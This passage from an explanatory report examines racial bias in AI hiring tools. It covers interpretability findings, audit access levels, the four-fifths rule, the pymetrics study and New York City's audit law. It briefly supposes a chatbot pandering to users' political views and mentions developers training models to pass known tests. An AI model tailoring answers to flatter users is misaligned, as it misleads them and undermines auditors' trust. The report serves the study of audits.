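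The researchers compared ten of these models with versions from before that training. The training increased the advantage for Black candidates about fivefold. In Olmo 3, whose training data are public, they also found that the training had shifted the model's internal representation of race towards a decision to hire, and that of disability away from one. Olmo 3's safety data contained about a third less material on the treatment of disabled people than of racial groups. This may explain the difference, but a comparison of three groups (race, gender and disability) is too small to establish it.

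The preference for Black candidates was not uniform. When a profile gave no work experience, the trained models penalised Black candidates more heavily than white candidates for the omission. Wang and colleagues compare this to an employer who expects less of a group and fills in missing information accordingly.

These results can be reconciled with those of Hofmann and colleagues, whose models assigned worse jobs to speakers of African American English. Dialect signals race less openly than a name or a stated race does, so the same model could favour an applicant with a typically Black name and reject one whose cover letter uses the dialect. An edit based on names or stated race might leave the bias against dialect in place, and Karvonen and Marks did not test theirs on dialect.

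Some researchers now look for bias that has not yet affected a model's answers. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) compared three small models' activations for sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" with those for claims of long study, and found a direction that represents how expert a user is. Pushing activations along this direction made answers more complex. In a hiring task, pushing them the other way cut the share of candidates Llama 3 accepted from 95% to 41%, so the direction influences decisions.

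The researchers then added a user's race, gender or income to questions about work. This sometimes changed the internal expertise score even when the answers stayed equally complex. The evidence for race is weak. Averaged over 20 professions, racial differences were not significant, and one model gave Black users higher scores than some other groups. Differences did appear in particular occupations. A bias that changes only an internal score harms nobody directly, but it could matter if a company uses the same model for a new task.

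### Where editing stops helping

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that erasing a concept from a model is "not a fairness guarantee", because race or gender may be entangled with information the task requires. For example, a résumé line listing two years as treasurer of a society for Black engineers reveals the candidate's race and also shows experience with budgets. An edit meant to remove race could also reduce the credit the model gives for that experience. If the edit is incomplete, an employer may trust a model that still uses race.

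Some disparities leave nothing to edit. A complete view of the hospital score's calculations would have shown only a sound forecast of medical bills.

An employer cannot determine which differences are unfair by looking inside a model. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues summarise, human employers gave equally qualified Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses. One company might see a model's 8% preference for Black candidates as discrimination, while another might welcome it as a partial correction for that disparity. US employment law generally favours the first view, because choosing an applicant because of race is disparate treatment whichever race benefits.

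## Auditing as a remedy

An employer that cannot inspect how a hiring model works can still audit it by counting how many people of each race it recommends. The problems an audit can uncover depend on who runs it and what they can see.

### Who audits, and with what access

A company's own staff can test a product and stop its release, but they work for the people who want to sell it. An outside firm is more independent but relies on the client for its fee and usually for its data. A regulator can demand records if the law allows it, but it needs enough staff to read them. Journalists and academic researchers don't answer to the company, but they often start only after a product has harmed someone, and many see only its outputs.

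*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers records of how a company built and uses the system, such as training data, design documents and the results of its own tests. Studies from earlier sections show what each kind of access can reveal.

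| Access | Example | What it revealed | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Gender guesses on parliament portraits | Far more errors for darker-skinned women | Why the errors happened |
| Records | A hospital's scores, bills and diagnoses | Cost was a poor stand-in for illness | How much the missed patients would have gained from the programme |
| Internals | Hiring models' representation of race | Where to edit out a racial preference | How applicants fare at real companies |

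An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so testing outputs can prove that a failure exists but not that there are none. A developer who knows the test can also train a model to pass it without fixing the cause. Researchers suspected something like this when the face services improved quickly on the portraits.

Examining a model's internals can give auditors stronger assurance. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no program can tell from the model's internal numbers whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to adjust its answers to please them. An auditor could run the same check for an applicant's race. The check can provide evidence that a model doesn't use race, but it can't show that a model does, because a model may represent race without using it.

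In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur argue that the law should guarantee auditors at least black-box access, which lets them test a system's outputs. They say that these tests show how the system behaves, whatever kind of model it uses, and that black-box access carries less risk than stronger forms of access. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors could limit the risk of leaks by working on company premises or running their tests through an interface that never releases the model. They note that more than 300 international inspectors already check nuclear facilities on site.

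The two papers mostly disagree about when a law should require more than the minimum. For finding racial disparities, records have often been more useful than access to a system's internal workings. For example, researchers found the hospital score's flaw only when they compared the scores with patients' diagnoses.

### Audits inside the company

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues set out a procedure for testing a product before its release. Most of them, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, worked at Google. One of their two invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

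1. Scoping. The auditors ask what the product is for and whom it could harm.
2. Mapping. They find out who built each part and list the ways it could fail. The booth might not work for autistic people, or for people from cultures where smiling for a photo is unusual.
3. Collecting documents. They gather records such as a description of the training photos. If a record is missing, they ask the engineers to write it or do so themselves.
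4. Testing. They try inputs chosen to make the product fail, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers.

For the photo booth, the company might retrain the model on more varied faces and keep the feature off unless customers turn it on. It might delay or cancel the other example, a tool that predicts child abuse, because a false alarm can separate a family and a missed case can leave a child in danger.

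This kind of check can prevent harm that outsiders could only document afterwards. Google's internal tests of its Nest camera are reportedly one example.

Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. They also leave open how far engineers should narrow the gap when auditors find that a product works less well for one group.

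### The four-fifths rule

US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule as a rough test for disparities in hiring. The rule uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning a disparity large enough to investigate.

Small groups can fall below 0.8 by luck, so investigators also check statistical significance. If two groups have n₁ and n₂ applicants and selection rates s₁ and s₂, and p is the selection rate for both groups together, then

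z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If a tool treated both groups alike, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction would turn up about one time in 20. Here are three invented jobs:

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio | z | Adverse impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 120 of 200 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.75 | 2.46 | Yes |
| Archivist | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.75 | 0.95 | No, could be chance |
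| Driver | 6,000 of 10,000 (60%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 0.83 | 14.21 | No, ratio above 0.8 |

The drivers' result passes the audit, but it is the hardest to defend. Chance cannot explain the disparity, and with equal selection rates, 1,000 more Black drivers would have been selected.

The rule also works poorly when a tool selects nearly everyone. If it selects 98% of white applicants and 88% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.90, which passes, although Black applicants are six times as likely to be rejected. A high ratio therefore does not show that a tool is fair, though a low one is a reason to look further. The federal employment commission has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

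### One vendor, 156 employers

Auditors can rarely apply this test to real decisions across many companies, because vendors keep the data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions. Every applicant had gone through software from the same vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

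Applicants played up to 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell the gameplay of at least 50 current employees, picked by the client, from that of random people in its database. The model therefore favoured applicants who played like those employees. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, which was 58% of them for the average position. The average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read them all, so the remaining applicants had little chance.

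Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the results for all positions and found no gap that would prompt an investigation. Bommasani and colleagues also found no such gap when they pooled the data, but they got a different result when they tested each position separately.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate of 58.3% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
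| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one such position | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had matched the top group's | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact against them. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%.

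When hundreds of positions are tested, some will fail by chance. The percentages in the table are corrected for this. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants and 1.9% against white applicants.

### How pooling hides a gap

An invented vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
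|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 1.00 |

Black applicants do no better than white applicants for either job, and the finance model clearly disadvantages them. Yet they do better than white applicants in the pooled figures, because most of them applied for the job where the software recommends nearly everyone. In the real data, pooling only narrowed the gap, but by enough to bring the ratio above 0.8.

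Bommasani and colleagues have good reason to prefer their method, since US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. Accepting more applicants for warehouse jobs doesn't help someone the vendor's system rejected for a finance job.

The vendor aimed to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that the seven models they inspected were built to avoid adverse impact in training. The gaps may have appeared anyway because real applicants differed from the people in the training data. An audit before release cannot rule this out, so someone has to check the model again once people have applied.

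The researchers also looked at what happens when many employers rely on one vendor. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. If ten employers each turned away 42% of applicants independently, only about one person in 6,000 would be rejected by all ten. Even after allowing for differences in how strict the positions were, more people were rejected for every position they applied to than chance would predict. The vendor reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could hurt several applications.

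These findings do not prove that any employer broke the law. An employer can argue that a test serves a business need, and the researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory test would have met that need equally well. They had no data on how well applicants would have done the job. Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, and screening by games may differ from screening by résumé.

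Stanford HAI's claim that these tools "increase racial bias" goes beyond the evidence, because the study did not compare them with human recruiters filling the same jobs. The paper does cite a large experiment with fictitious applicants, which found discrimination against people with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That figure measures something different, so it can't show whether people or software discriminate more.

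### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

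The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply fully, though it might then face a lawsuit under other laws. Publicity is meant to push companies towards fairer tools and let applicants avoid the worst ones. But avoiding a tool is hard for someone who needs a job, especially as employers generally don't have to offer another way to apply.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Coverage depends on how they use a tool, so two companies could use the same model and only one would need an audit. The law applies only if employers rely solely on the tool's output, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement.

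In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers a few months after enforcement began and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because a company with no audit might not use such software or might have decided that its software fell outside the definition.

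Withholding an audit can also be safer for an employer than publishing it. At $1,500 a day, one violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspected that employers were posting favourable audits and withholding bad ones, and that lawyers might advise employers to break the audit law rather than give evidence to a plaintiff.

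### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Two of the researchers work for the ACLU, which campaigns on the issue, but the team published its data and code.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This isn't necessarily worse than the earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of the ratios in their smaller collection of reports were above 0.8. Those reports contained about 30 ratios each, so most of them could include a low one even if only one ratio in 25 was low.

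Missing data are a bigger problem than low ratios. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and several audits lacked it for far more people than they counted. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 60% of white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.83, and another 40 applicants were of unknown race. If all 40 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would fall to 36% (50 of 140) and the ratio to 0.60. If the tool selected them instead, the Black rate would be 64%, higher than the white rate.

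Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If these people had the same racial and gender mix as everyone else, the figure would be 28%. An auditor could at least publish such a range, as pollsters publish a margin of error.

Auditors can use invented test data if a tool has too little historical data, and about one report in six did so. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores would show almost no bias even if the tool was biased.

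When software scores applicants, audits under the law compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers hire everyone in the top half. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants take a test, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, meaning the rates are equal. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 18 of them are white, 2% of Black applicants and 18% of white applicants get interviews, a ratio of 0.11. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues raised this weakness in their 2023 paper, *Local Law 144*, before enforcement began. They worked for Holistic AI, which later became one of the most frequent auditors under the law.

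The city also lets auditors combine data from several employers and jobs, the same kind of pooling that hid the gaps at pymetrics. An employer can post an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different companies and could not identify the job in 62% of the audits.

Some auditors and vendors described these results very confidently. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

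### Enforcement since 2023

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits, reported in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

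The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and help from the city's technology office. But it refused to study why so few people complained, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had found. With so few complaints and so many lost calls, the city had little basis for saying violations were rare.

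Enforcement may have become tougher since then. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale reported in November that the department had more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and told companies to expect more aggressive action. The report concerns the department's work in general, and it is unconfirmed whether any change has reached hiring software. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

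### Other laws on hiring software

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, although most rent their software. A lawsuit against Workday, a large maker of personnel software, could make vendors legally responsible too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says Workday's screening tools helped reject him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him sue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described the case in October 2026 as a test of whether AI vendors can face discrimination claims.

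If vendors can be liable, they will have a reason to test their systems separately for each job, because an average across all jobs would not protect them from a claim by someone who applied for a job where the results are worst.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281), and a federal retreat followed in 2026. Workers can still sue under the Civil Rights Act, but they need evidence, and an applicant who knows only about their own rejection cannot calculate an impact ratio.

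Some states are filling part of the gap. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covered hiring and health care, but its legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, and legal challenges have delayed it further.

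The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and imposes duties on both its vendors and the employers who use it. The Act originally set these duties to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

### Whether audits change anything

Many of New York's audits provide little information, partly because employers choose and pay the auditor and can often choose the data. Payment alone need not make an audit unreliable, since companies also pay the accountants who check their books. But Casper and colleagues point out that US law requires financial auditors to avoid conflicts of interest and follow common standards, and that a public board oversees them. New York requires its auditors to be independent, but its rules give them wide freedom over data and methods.

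Audits have led to improvements elsewhere. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell sharply after researchers named the company, and the maker of the hospital score helped test a better label. In both cases, outsiders chose the test, found a specific fault and published it. New York's law instead requires a number that the employer helps produce, and the employer doesn't have to act if the number is bad.

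Legislators could fix much of this without new technology by requiring separate results for each job, a range that allows for missing data, and the same cut-off the employer uses. Gerchick and colleagues also propose that companies file their audits with the regulator, which would publish them in one place. At present, a company can overwrite last year's audit by posting a new one at the same web address.

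A fixed threshold would give the law some force, but the drivers' example shows that a company could pass with a ratio of 0.83 despite a large and persistent gap. A threshold also encourages auditors to try different data until the ratio passes.

Independent research has produced the best evidence so far, but it depends on companies' goodwill. The Stanford study was possible because pymetrics had collected applicants' race and agreed to share the data. Bommasani and colleagues worry that other vendors will now decide it is safer not to collect or share such data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the EU already does for the largest online platforms.
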